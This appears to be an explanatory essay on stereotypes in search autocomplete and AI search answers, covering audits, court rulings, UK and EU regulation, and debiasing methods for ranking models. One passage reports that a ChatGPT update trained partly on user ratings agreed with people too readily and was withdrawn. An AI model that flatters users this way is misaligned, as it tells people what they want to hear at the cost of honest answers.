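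A web page has the most influence on an AI-generated answer when few other pages cover the subject. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of its errors in 2024, cites the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked this before, and one of the only pages on the subject was satire, which the overview repeated. There were presumably few serious pages about being alone with a Norwegian either. With so little to summarise, the model probably relied more on associations from its training, though Google has not confirmed this.

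The two kinds of bias also need different fixes. If popularity ranking produces "are Jews evil", the company can look up how many people searched for it and delete that entry. A model can answer "I'm alone with an Algerian" badly even if no one has typed it before, and there is no entry to delete. The company has to retrain the model, change its instructions, choose different source pages or withhold the answer. Withholding the answer is the closest equivalent to showing no autocomplete suggestions, and users would lose very little for a query like this one.

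### Language models given autocomplete prompts

In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij collected stereotypes from search suggestions and tested which ones language models of the time had learned. They had the models fill in a missing word in sentences about each group. The attitudes expressed towards the same group differed between models. When the researchers trained the models further on articles from particular news sources, the stereotypes shifted quickly.

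That is the best experimental evidence that the associations come from the training text, because the researchers changed the text and the associations changed with it. The models were much smaller than today's and had not been trained to answer users politely, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would express a stereotype.

In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), Leidinger and Rogers tested seven models that did have such training. They used prompts in the style of their search engine audit and measured how often a model refused, how toxic its answer was, whether the sentiment was positive or negative, and how much regard the answer showed for the group. They ran the prompts with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text) that told the model to be safe.

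The safety instruction reduced stereotyping but did not end it. Prompts about ethnic groups and sexual orientation drew particularly toxic answers, and prompts that combined two identities, such as an ethnicity and a gender, drew a disproportionate share of the stereotypes. Search engines had heavily moderated suggestions about ethnicity and sexual orientation, but developers had evidently not applied the same caution to the models.

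The seven models are now old. Saliou's test suggests that nationality and ethnicity still affect current chatbots' answers, but it was a newsroom experiment that covered only one situation, so it can't show whether the problem has shrunk since 2024. Repeating the 2024 audit on current models, with each prompt run many times to average out random variation in the answers, would show whether it has.

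### Whether users can entrench a biased answer

Clicks can raise an autocomplete suggestion's count, but an AI answer has no such count. Reading the warning about Algerians, or clicking a link beneath it, changes the model only if the company later retrains it using a record of that behaviour.

Some companies do train on users' reactions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to help train an update. It withdrew the update because the model agreed with people too readily, and it thought the ratings had contributed. The problem was flattery, not prejudice, but it suggests that ratings can teach a model to tell people what they like to hear.

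The same could happen with stereotypes, but this is conjecture. Many people who type "I'm alone with an Algerian" without having read about the controversy may already be nervous, and they might rate a warning as helpful. However, someone appalled by the answer can press thumbs-down, whereas a logged search doesn't record disapproval. The outcome would depend on who rates the answers, and a small minority could be outvoted as easily as in a query log.

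A search engine would come closer to autocomplete's feedback loop if it listed follow-up questions, recorded which ones people selected and trained on that record. Position bias would then favour the questions at the top, as it does in autocomplete. AI Mode accepts follow-up questions, and Google's new search box generates suggestions for longer queries, but this doesn't establish that Google trains on the selections.

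Answers can also return to the system when people post them or websites copy them, because a later model may learn from those pages or retrieve them. The answer that mentioned its own controversy suggests that this retrieval already happens. The result was good in that case because nearly everyone writing about the warnings was criticising them. If nobody notices a stereotype, nobody will criticise it, and the system might find only pages that repeat it.

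## Court rulings and regulations on autocomplete

Google has often answered complaints about its suggestions by saying they reflect what people search for. Courts have had to decide whether this is a legal defence, since no employee writes the suggestions and the people whose searches produced them usually did nothing unlawful. In May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for suggestions that damage a person's reputation, but in principle only after it had learned of them.

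### The German ruling of 2013

The case was separate from Bettina Wulff's lawsuit. The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online, and its founder and chairman, whom the published judgment calls R.S. In May 2010 R.S. found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He denied any link to either and said no search result showed one. The claimants obtained an interim injunction and served it on Google's representative in Germany, after which the suggestions disappeared. Google refused to accept the injunction as final, so the claimants sued for a permanent ban and their legal costs. R.S. also asked for compensation.

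According to *Germany*, an article by the European digital rights group EDRi, Google had argued that it had no control over the combinations of words. Two courts in Cologne ruled in its favour. The appeal court held that an average user would take "R.S. fraud" to mean only that earlier users had searched for those words or that they appeared in linked pages, not that Google was calling R.S. a fraudster. That was true, so R.S. had to put up with the suggestion. The claimants had submitted a survey of how people understood the suggestions and asked for an expert opinion poll, but the judges saw no need for one because they considered themselves average users.

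The feedback loop complicates the appeal court's reasoning. If some people selected "R.S. fraud" only because they saw it in the list, Google's suggestion helped cause the searches it supposedly reflected.

The Federal Court rejected the appeal court's reading because users expect a suggested word to have something to do with the name they typed, or at least think this possible. Google offers the most frequent combinations because experience has shown that they are often helpful. The court therefore read "R.S. fraud" as a statement that R.S. had a factual connection to fraud.

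The court also held that this statement was Google's own, because Google's program, not a third party, had analysed users' behaviour and combined the words. Google therefore could not rely on the German law that limits the liability of companies that merely store or pass on other people's information. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary published by Stanford University, describes Google in this case as a creator of content, not an intermediary.

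Finally, the court weighed R.S.'s rights against Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business. It took into account that users benefit from autocomplete, but decided that R.S. did not have to tolerate false statements of fact. It assumed for this purpose his denials were true.

### Why liability began with a complaint

According to the legal database IRIS Merlin's summary of the ruling, Google could be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions. It is therefore not liable as soon as a suggestion appears, even if the suggestion is its own content. The court considered developing the software a lawful business activity and noted that defamatory combinations arise only when users search in certain ways.

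The court thought checking every suggestion in advance would make autocomplete impossible to run, or at least unreasonably difficult. It accepted that a search engine might need preventive filters for some material, such as child pornography, but thought no filter could catch every violation of someone's rights in advance. Google therefore had to check a suggestion only once it knew of a violation. After a complaint from the person affected, it also had to prevent such violations in future.

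Some legal scholars saw the ruling as a reasonable balance. Others found it contradictory, because the court called the suggestions Google's own content but applied a rule it had developed for companies that host other people's posts. The rule also gives Google a reason to remove whatever people complain about, since investigating a complaint costs more than losing one suggestion.

The Federal Court sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne, which decided it in April 2014. R.S. won on "Scientology" because Google had at first refused to remove it, but lost on "fraud" because Google had removed it promptly. He received no compensation. By the time anyone complains, a suggestion may already have attracted many extra searches, and the ruling does not require Google to discount them when it ranks other suggestions.

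### Rulings in other countries

Courts elsewhere have disagreed about the same defence, even within France. AlgorithmWatch reports that a Belgian court ruled in Google's favour in 2007, while a Paris court ruled against it in December 2009 for adding "arnaque" (scam) to a company's name. In 2011 a court in Milan ordered Google to stop suggesting "truffatore" (conman) after a businessman's name. That year a French appeal court sided with Google in the case of the man whose name Google had completed with "rapist".

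In every case that AlgorithmWatch reviewed, Google argued that the suggestions were automatic and outside its control. Most of the judges replied that Google could remove pornographic suggestions when it wanted to. This is a good response to Google's argument, but it is less convincing for defamation, because software can recognise a pornographic word but can't tell whether a particular businessman is a conman.

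### Why groups usually have no claim

The claimants in these cases were people or companies named in the suggestions. "Women should be slaves" names nobody, so it is unclear who could sue over it. The German judgment does not discuss suggestions about groups, but its reasoning suggests that a claim over one would probably fail. The court relied on a false connection between a negative word and a real person's name. A woman who sued would have to show that the suggestion violated her own rights, and a sentence about what women should do is not a statement of fact that she could prove false.

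The law therefore gives the clearest protection against suggestions that filters have the most difficulty catching, and the least against those that a simple template would often catch, such as "are Jews evil". The court's objection that advance checks are impractical is much weaker for common insults about groups, which the court never had to consider.

Companies also have other ways to protect themselves. According to AlgorithmWatch, some firms offer to pay workers on Mechanical Turk to search for chosen terms to push an unwelcome suggestion down the list. This might work for a small company's name, but a women's organisation would need an enormous number of searches to change the suggestions for "women should".

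A lawsuit in France came closer to a claim on behalf of a group. Anti-racism organisations, including SOS Racisme, sued Google because its autocomplete added "juif" (Jewish) to the names of celebrities. They argued that Google was in effect creating "ethnic files", which French law forbids. The parties settled in 2012 without publishing the terms, but AlgorithmWatch reports that Google agreed to remove "is a Jew" from its suggestions.

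The organisations could act without waiting for a celebrity to sue, and they did not need to show that the suggestions were false. Some of the celebrities may well have been Jewish, so the German court's reasoning about false statements would not have helped them. But the argument about ethnic files depended on the suggestions naming people. "Are Jews evil", which Google was suggesting in Britain four years later, insults Jewish people without identifying any of them, so it does not create anything like a file. The case also ended in a settlement, which left no ruling for other groups to rely on.

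### The United Kingdom's codes for search engines

Regulators can act on a suggestion even if no individual has brought a claim. In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 tasks the communications regulator, Ofcom, with writing codes of practice for search engines. One of the Act's schedules, *Codes of practice under section 41* (2024), sets the objectives for those codes. Under these objectives, a search engine should protect its UK users from harm, including harm from its algorithms and from features "such as a predictive search functionality", the Act's term for autocomplete.

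Under Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2025), general search engines with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK should give users an easy way to report suggestions that they think lead towards "priority illegal content", the offences that the Act treats as most important. The company should then consider whether the wording of the suggestion creates a "clear and material risk" that users will encounter illegal content and, if it does, stop showing the suggestion to anyone in the UK. The wording of this measure is the same in Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of search code*, which includes later amendments.

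The first version of the code came into force in March 2025. A government *Explanatory memorandum* states that the code's measures are not mandatory. A company counts as complying with the law if it follows all the relevant ones, but it can use other measures instead if it can show that they work equally well.

Any UK user can make such a report, so a suggestion about a group can now be challenged even when nobody has the right to sue over it. The main limitation is that the company assesses where the suggestion leads, not whether it is demeaning. Hate is among the harms the codes address, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* (2024), but most prejudiced web pages are legal. In England and Wales, the offences of stirring up hatred cover race, religion and sexual orientation but not sex, so the code is even less useful against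 sexist suggestions.

A separate code, Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services* (2025), extends the same procedure to suggestions that lead to certain legal content harmful to children. Under the Act, this includes pornography and content that is abusive about people's race, religion or sex, or incites hatred against them on those grounds. The code has been in force since July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services entered into force*.

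The children's code may also affect what adults see. It applies to any part of a search engine that does not use age checks to keep children out, and companies should remove harmful suggestions from those parts for all UK users. Google lets people search without proving their age, so a removal would probably apply to nearly all UK users.

On a plain reading, the German ruling and the two British codes would treat some familiar suggestions as follows:

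| Suggestion | German ruling | UK code on illegal content | UK code for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| bettina wulff escort | Removal once she complains, if the claim is false | Probably not covered | Covered if it leads to pornography |
| are jews evil | Probably no claim | Covered if it leads to illegal hate content | Covered if it leads to abuse of Jews or incitement against them |
| women should be slaves | Probably no claim | Probably not covered | Covered if it leads to abuse of women or incitement against them |
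| girls are bad at math | Probably no claim | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The suggestion "are Jews evil" might well have met the test in one or both codes, because a neo-Nazi website was among the top results for it in 2016. If it had led only to articles about antisemitism, neither code would have required Google to remove it, even though everyone who typed "are jews" would still have seen it.

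Like the German ruling, the measures also have the weakness of relying on someone to report a suggestion. They do not require a search engine to look for biased suggestions before users see them, compare its suggestions for different groups, or change how it learns from clicks.

### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act can cover patterns that no single complaint would reveal. It requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing, to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover their algorithmic systems. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and effects on gender-based violence.

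The article that sets out this duty does not mention autocomplete but very probably covers it, because autocomplete is an algorithmic system and part of the search service. One offensive suggestion would hardly be a systemic risk, but a consistent difference between the suggestions for men and women could be.

Under the Act, the company first assesses its own risks, though outside auditors and the European Commission can challenge its assessment. A company could acknowledge that autocomplete spreads stereotypes but conclude that its existing filters are enough. The Act does not specify how many biased suggestions are too many.

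Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request access to a company's data to study systemic risks in the EU. If a search engine records which queries people typed and which suggestions they selected, researchers could use those records to measure how much its suggestions add to searches for a stereotype. The company can object on grounds such as security or trade secrets, so access is not guaranteed.

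### Who users think should decide

The rules leave most decisions about individual suggestions to companies. The 20 people Jhaver interviewed broadly accepted this, and expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. They agreed that companies should at least remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content. This is close to the standard in Ofcom's first code. The interviewees also cited "truth" and "decency" as reasons to moderate false news and stereotypes about social groups, which would go well beyond that code.

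They were less sure how to handle borderline suggestions. They saw moderation as a compromise between the quality of information and access to different views, but found it hard to say how a company should reach that compromise. They also thought lawmakers, website owners and users had a role.

The interviewees complained that reporting tools are hard to find. This matters for any rule that relies on reports, because the company will have little to review if few people find the tools. Ofcom's measures call for an easy way to report, and its children's code asks some services to publish instructions, with separate sections for children and parents. But the measure on suggestions does not require the company to tell people what it decided, which the interviewees wanted to know. They also wanted to see the sources behind each suggestion.

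People may be less willing to accept removal than these interviews suggest. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) reports a representative survey of 398 American adults about misleading or offensive search results. Respondents most supported informing users about such content and least supported removing it completely. Those who were more conservative or trusted search results less were more likely to oppose moderation. However, the survey did not cover autocomplete suggestions. Removing a suggestion takes away much less than removing a result, since anyone can still type the query and see the same pages. A warning would also work less well for autocomplete, because people would read the stereotype along with the warning.

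## Ways of training autocomplete that would weaken the bias

Most of the legal remedies deal with one suggestion at a time, after someone has complained. Search engines could also change how autocomplete learns from its users, which would affect suggestions that nobody has reported.

Biased suggestions stay on the list because autocomplete amplifies whatever it already shows, and because some biased queries are popular without any help from the list. Measuring what users want to search for more accurately can reduce the amplification. But in the invented log for "women should", all 400 people who searched for "women should stay at home" may have meant to, in which case an engine that measured their intentions perfectly would still put it at the top. Biased queries that many people intend to make will stay on the list unless the engine takes its suggestions from somewhere else or ranks them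 with a different goal.

### Counting typed queries separately

The simplest way to reduce amplification is to rank suggestions by typed queries alone. In the model of lock-in from the section on Bettina Wulff, 30% of searchers take the top suggestion whatever they wanted, 20% want A and 25% want B. With A on top, A accounts for 44% of logged searches and B for 17.5%. If the engine ignores selections, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.20 = 14% while B's remains 17.5%, so B moves into first place. B then stays first because selections still don't affect the ranking.

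Counting only typed queries leaves out the many people who select a suggestion because it is exactly the query they wanted and selecting it is quicker. Suppose 200 people want a query that is on the list, and 150 of them select it. Another 120 want a query that isn't on the list, so all of them type it. The typed counts put the second query ahead by 120 to 50, although fewer people wanted it. If the engine then swaps the two and people behave the same way, the counts become 200 for the first query and 30 for the second, and the engine has to swap them back.

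A compromise is to count each selection as a fraction of a typed query, equal to the share of selections that people would have typed anyway. The fall in British searches for "are Jews evil" gives a rough idea of this fraction. If the suggestion caused a tenth of the searches, and people made half of the searches by selecting it, then it caused a fifth of the selections, and each selection should count as 0.8 of a typed query. The figure of one half is a guess, and the fraction could be much lower for a suggestion that people select mainly out of curiosity.

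The engine would have to record how people submitted each query, as Yahoo's keystroke log did, and leave selections out of the ranking model's training examples or discount them there too. That takes little work, but a bigger worry is that it would make suggestions easier to manipulate. Suppose someone pays for 100 fake typed searches under a prefix that has 200 genuine typed queries and 1,000 selections. The fake searches would make up about 8% of all queries under that prefix, but a third of the typed ones.

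No large search engine company appears to have said publicly that it counts typed queries separately, and there seems to be no published test of whether doing so would reduce biased suggestions.

### Weighting clicks by the chance that people saw them

An engine can also keep the clicks and correct them for position bias. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) showed how to do this for search results by dividing each click by the probability that users look at that position. This gives less weight to clicks near the top of a list, where people are more likely to look, and more to clicks lower down, as *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains.

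Suppose one suggestion gets 40 clicks in a position that everyone sees, and another gets 15 in a position that a quarter of people see. Dividing each count by the share of people who see that position leaves the first at 40 and raises the second to 15 / 0.25 = 60, so the second ranks higher.

The developer has to estimate how often people look at each position. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used the share of clicks at each position to set weights for web results, from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. This amounts to assuming that people see the tenth result about 40% as often as the first. For autocomplete, the weights probably need to rise more steeply, since people in the eye-tracking study barely glanced at the last suggestion.

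Large weights make the data noisy, however. If only 1% of users look at a position, one accidental click there counts as 100, so engineers often cap the weights. Weighting also can't help a query that the engine never shows, because that query gets no clicks.

Trust causes a further problem. According to *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022), people are more likely to click on a high-ranked item against their own preference because they trust the ranking. For an item at position k, this gives

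P(click) = α × P(user prefers the item) + β

where α and β depend on the position. Dividing by the chance that people looked leaves β in the count. The lock-in model has the same form, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 for the top suggestion. Since everyone in that model sees the top suggestion, dividing by 1 leaves A at 44%. To recover the 20% who wanted A, the engine has to subtract 0.3 first and then divide by 0.7.

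*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) refines the method by adding a second weight for how likely a search is to attract any click. It does so because people click on only one or two results even when many are relevant, which can make good results look unwanted. The problem is probably worse for suggestions, since a user can select only one.

Li and colleagues at Yahoo tested a related correction on suggestions themselves. Their model estimates whether users stopped to look at a list of suggestions and how far down they read. On computers, it reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.573 for the last list before a click, compared with 0.534 for popularity ranking. Correcting for what people saw therefore improved the predictions, but the researchers did not check how it affected offensive suggestions.

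### Hiding or shuffling suggestions for a few users

The engine can hide suggestions from a small random group of users to measure what people search for without them, which clicks alone can't show. In the lock-in example, 20% of this group would search for A and 25% for B, while A would still be far ahead among everyone else. The engine could rank suggestions by the group's searches, or use those searches to estimate how much to discount selections.

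For a common prefix, the group can be small. With 1,000 people, the five-point gap between A and B would be a little over twice its standard error, which is just about convincing. Measuring how much one suggestion adds to its own searches takes more people. If hiding it reduces its share from 20% to 18%, the engine needs about 6,000 people with the suggestion and 6,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A search engine could probably find that many for "women should", but if only 100 people a month type a prefix, a 1% group would contain one person a month.

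The same people would have to stay in the group for some time, because someone who saw a suggestion last week might type it from memory. They would also lose autocomplete's help with typing.

Shuffling the list shows which suggestions people prefer when position gives none of them an advantage, but only among those the engine already shows. Yahoo displayed its top ten suggestions in random order for a small share of its traffic, and Li and colleagues analysed 21,154 of these sessions. Popularity ranking scored 0.485 on them, compared with 0.534 on ordinary computer traffic. Roughly a tenth of its apparent accuracy may therefore have come from people selecting whatever was at the top.

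Shuffling was probably inconvenient for users. Sessions with shuffled lists averaged 16.15 prefixes, compared with 11.83 in the ordinary test data, although the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways. An earlier experiment with web results limited the inconvenience by shuffling only four of them. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) reports that the experiment ran for a week in 2010 and also gave an accurate measure of position bias.

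Hiding biased suggestions is a safer experiment than shuffling the list, because shuffling ten suggestions would move an offensive one from tenth place to the top for one user in ten.

### Taking suggestions from links instead of searches

These corrections would leave "women should stay at home" at the top if enough people wanted to search for it. One way to avoid this is to take suggestions from link text instead of searches, as Hiemstra did in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*.

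Hiemstra used the links on about half a billion English web pages from early 2009 and kept every phrase that occurred at least 15 times, which left 46 million possible suggestions. The comparison was with 3.3 million different queries from AOL's 2006 log. Hiemstra then tested how well each source predicted 952 later AOL searches, using mean reciprocal rank:

| What the user has typed | Search log | Link texts |
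|---|---|---|
| 3 characters | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| 5 characters | 0.227 | 0.180 |
| 1 word | 0.271 | 0.251 |
| 2 words | 0.354 | 0.415 |
| 3 words | 0.365 | 0.440 |

The links did better from two words on, which covers many prefixes about social groups, such as "women should".

But the test may overstate that advantage. The searches averaged 2.6 words, and when a search had only two words, the test entered both, leaving nothing to predict. The links also supplied about 14 times as many phrases as the log, and a large search engine has far more queries than AOL recorded in a few months. On the other hand, the web pages dated from three years after the searches, which probably made it harder for the links to match topical queries.

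Selecting a suggestion doesn't create a link, so training autocomplete on link texts would break the most direct part of the feedback loop. However, Hiemstra did not measure whether this reduced offensive suggestions, and link texts are also biased. They often repeat page titles, and Google's results in 2016 included a video called "Why the Jews are Evil". Titles of articles about prejudice could also become suggestions. If enough sites linked to the Global Voices article about autocomplete by its title, a suggestion would begin with "women should be submissive", although the rest of the title would make the context clear.

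Hiemstra acknowledges that people can also manipulate links and that suggestions taken from links may be slower to reflect news. No large search engine is known to have replaced its query log with links.

### Ranking suggestions by how useful their results are

A search engine could also keep using its query log but change what counts as a good suggestion. Block, Kidambi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion*, argue that users often don't know which query will find what they need, so an engine that imitates them can only suggest queries as good as the ones they already make. Their method ranks each suggestion by how easily its results lead people to something they want.

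Suppose a shopper types part of a query, completes it and clicks on the fifth product in the results. The system looks up where that product would have appeared for other queries. Block and colleagues assume in their experiments that the chance of seeing a product is inversely proportional to its position. A query that puts the product second therefore scores (1/2) / (1/5) = 2.5, and one that puts it tenth scores (1/10) / (1/5) = 0.5. The shopper's own query always scores 1. A model then learns to predict from the prefix and other information which queries will score highly.

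In simulated searches based on Amazon product titles, the model's top suggestion scored 1.297 on average, compared with 2.587 for choosing the best query every time. On data from a real online shop, the model scored 1.979 out of a possible 3.890, so shoppers would have been nearly twice as likely to find the product. Both figures are estimated from past searches, without showing shoppers the new suggestions.

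The researchers also used the simulation to test the correction for position. The score was 1.297 with the correction and 1.200 without it. When they deliberately assumed that attention fell much faster down the list than it really did, the score was 1.192, so a bad estimate of what people see can be slightly worse than no correction.

Ranking suggestions by usefulness, measured by whether people open a result, could weaken the feedback loop because selecting a suggestion would no longer be enough to promote it. Someone who selected "women should be slaves" out of shock and left without opening a page would not help it rank higher. But someone who opened a result would, whether they agreed with the page or were only curious. In 2016, a click on the neo-Nazi page among the results for "are Jews evil" would have counted as evidence that the query was useful.

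Shopping data can carry bias too. If most people who buy dolls buy them for girls, the shop may rank popular dolls highly for "toys for girls". The method would then reward the suggestion "toys for girls" for leading to a purchase. Block and colleagues did not measure bias or offensiveness, so their results don't show whether the suggestions became more or less stereotyped.

The idea is older than their method. An Amazon patent, *Search query autocompletion*, describes collecting the phrases that appeared most often in recent "successful" searches. The patent doesn't prove that Amazon used the idea, and counting successful searches would still favour popular ones.

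### Penalising toxic completions during training

When a language model writes the suggestions, developers can train it to avoid bad ones by penalising them. They can also steer the model word by word as it writes, but *DQAC* (M, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) notes that this adds delay. Autocomplete must respond quickly, so penalties during training are attractive.

*Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that learns to reject bad completions. During training, the model writes several completions and a much larger model scores their quality. The first model then learns to give acceptable completions a higher probability than a "reject" marker, and bad ones a lower probability. When someone uses the search box, the system discards every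 completion that ranks below the marker. The whole process takes 20 milliseconds, so the app doesn't need a separate filter that would slow it down.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on 10,000 samples from the app's logs. The last column below shows how often at least one of four suggestions was toxic. They adjusted this figure upwards for systems that showed fewer suggestions, because showing fewer would otherwise make a system look safer.

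| Method | Right query among the suggestions | Toxic lists (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity ranking | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Language model trained on non-toxic queries | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Kuaishou's model without the penalty | 31.7% | 19.3% |
| Kuaishou's model with the penalty | 29.4% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed about two thirds of the toxic lists and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Popularity ranking was both the least accurate method and the most toxic. On prefixes that were themselves toxic, the penalty reduced the share of toxic lists from 50.5% to 18.0%, but the right query appeared 4.2% of the time instead of 13.6%. Wang and colleagues regard that loss as desirable because many of those queries were ones the app should not suggest.

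Kuaishou has deployed the system, which serves hundreds of millions of people. But "toxic" here covers sexual content, politically sensitive content and spelling mistakes. When people checked 3,000 suggestions from the live system, the share of bad ones had fallen by 0.81 percentage points, with fewer typing errors accounting for the largest part of the drop. None of their categories covered stereotypes. The same training could also suppress criticism of a government if a company labelled it sensitive.

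The penalty can also suppress harmless suggestions about social groups. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text because it mentions a minority. A language model trained with such a classifier can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the group. In autocomplete, that would do the same harm as a blocklist that bars the word "gay".

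Faal and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the classifier on several related tasks, with about 1.8 million labelled comments, so that it relied less on the names of groups. They then used the classifier to train a small language model, GPT-2, and penalised the model for moving too far from its original way of writing. They report less toxic text than earlier methods produced, including for prompts about gender, race and religion. The experiment supports the approach but doesn't show how well it would work for search suggestions, because GPT-2 is now very old and wrote ordinary prose.

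Developers also have to decide what to reward alongside safety. Kuaishou reported a 4.08% rise in the rate at which people clicked on suggestions. When Yuan and colleagues tested Apple's system on 10% of its traffic, people accepted 3.46% more suggestions and typed 5.44% fewer characters. These are gains in convenience, but if the engine trains on those selections without correcting them, more of its data will come from the suggestions it showed.

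### Swapping identity terms before release

A company could run the auditors' test, with different groups in the same prefix, before it releases a new filter or ranking model.

The test works best on filters. If a filter bars "are Jews evil", it should also bar the same question about Muslims, Catholics and women. Combining 50 groups with 80 common insults gives the 4,000 queries from the earlier example, which software can check quickly. People then need to review only the insults that the filter bars for some groups but not others. If it barred 78 of the 80 insults about Jews but only 40 of the same insults about women, the developers would know what to fix before anyone saw a suggestion.

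The lists of suggestions are harder to compare, because people search for different things about different groups. Google makes this point about cities, and it applies to people too. "Women should get mammograms" is useful advice for many women, and a good engine would probably suggest the equivalent for men less often. Instead of expecting identical suggestions, developers could compare how often each group gets an insulting or empty list.

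A filter can apply the same rule to every group and still miss a stereotype. One that allows both "girls should play softball" and "boys should play softball" treats girls and boys the same, although only the first suggestion reinforces a stereotype.

Faal and colleagues similarly tested their language model on about 23,000 prompts covering different genders, races and religions. There is no clear public evidence that any large search engine requires its autocomplete to pass such a test before release. The test would cost little, and a company could weight the results by how often people type each prefix.

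### Limits that popularity can't override

Search engines already apply some rules regardless of how popular a query is. Google says autocomplete should not shock people with unexpected or unwanted predictions, and gives this as a reason some popular searches don't appear. But if Google applies such a rule only after ranking, the ranking model can still learn from the queries the rule blocks.

A developer can build the limit into training instead. Apple's system only deducts points from an unsafe list, and Yuan and colleagues set the size of the deduction partly according to business needs. Giving every unsafe list a total score of zero, as the system already does for lists in the wrong format, would stop an unsafe list from scoring higher than a safe one.

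*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar separation at RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Its training method keeps "non-negotiable safeguards" apart from the qualities that make an answer useful, and it combines fixed rules with language models that experts have calibrated. In a live test, people searched again 2.81% less often, which is a measure of usefulness rather than bias. The system writes answers to searches, not autocomplete suggestions, but the result suggests that a company can impose firm limits without making its search worse.

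A strict limit makes a filter's mistakes more harmful. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless suggestions, about 10% of lists of ten harmless suggestions will contain at least one false alarm. Giving all those lists a score of zero would teach the model to avoid many good suggestions. Penalising only the flagged suggestion and scoring the rest of the list as usual would be better.

The test that developers use to compare rankings also has to change. In the invented log for "women should", suppressing "women should stay at home" lowered the score because 400 of the 1,000 searchers wanted that query. If the company has decided never to suggest it, it makes little sense to penalise the system for leaving it out. On the other 600 searches, the list without the barred query scores 0.64, while the original list scores only 0.32 because that query takes up the top line. Scoring only those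 600 searches would give developers a reason to prefer the list that follows the rule.

This change could also hide excessive blocking, because a company that blocked thousands of harmless queries would exclude them from the test too. In the example, the test leaves out 40% of searches, so the developer would need to report that share with the score.
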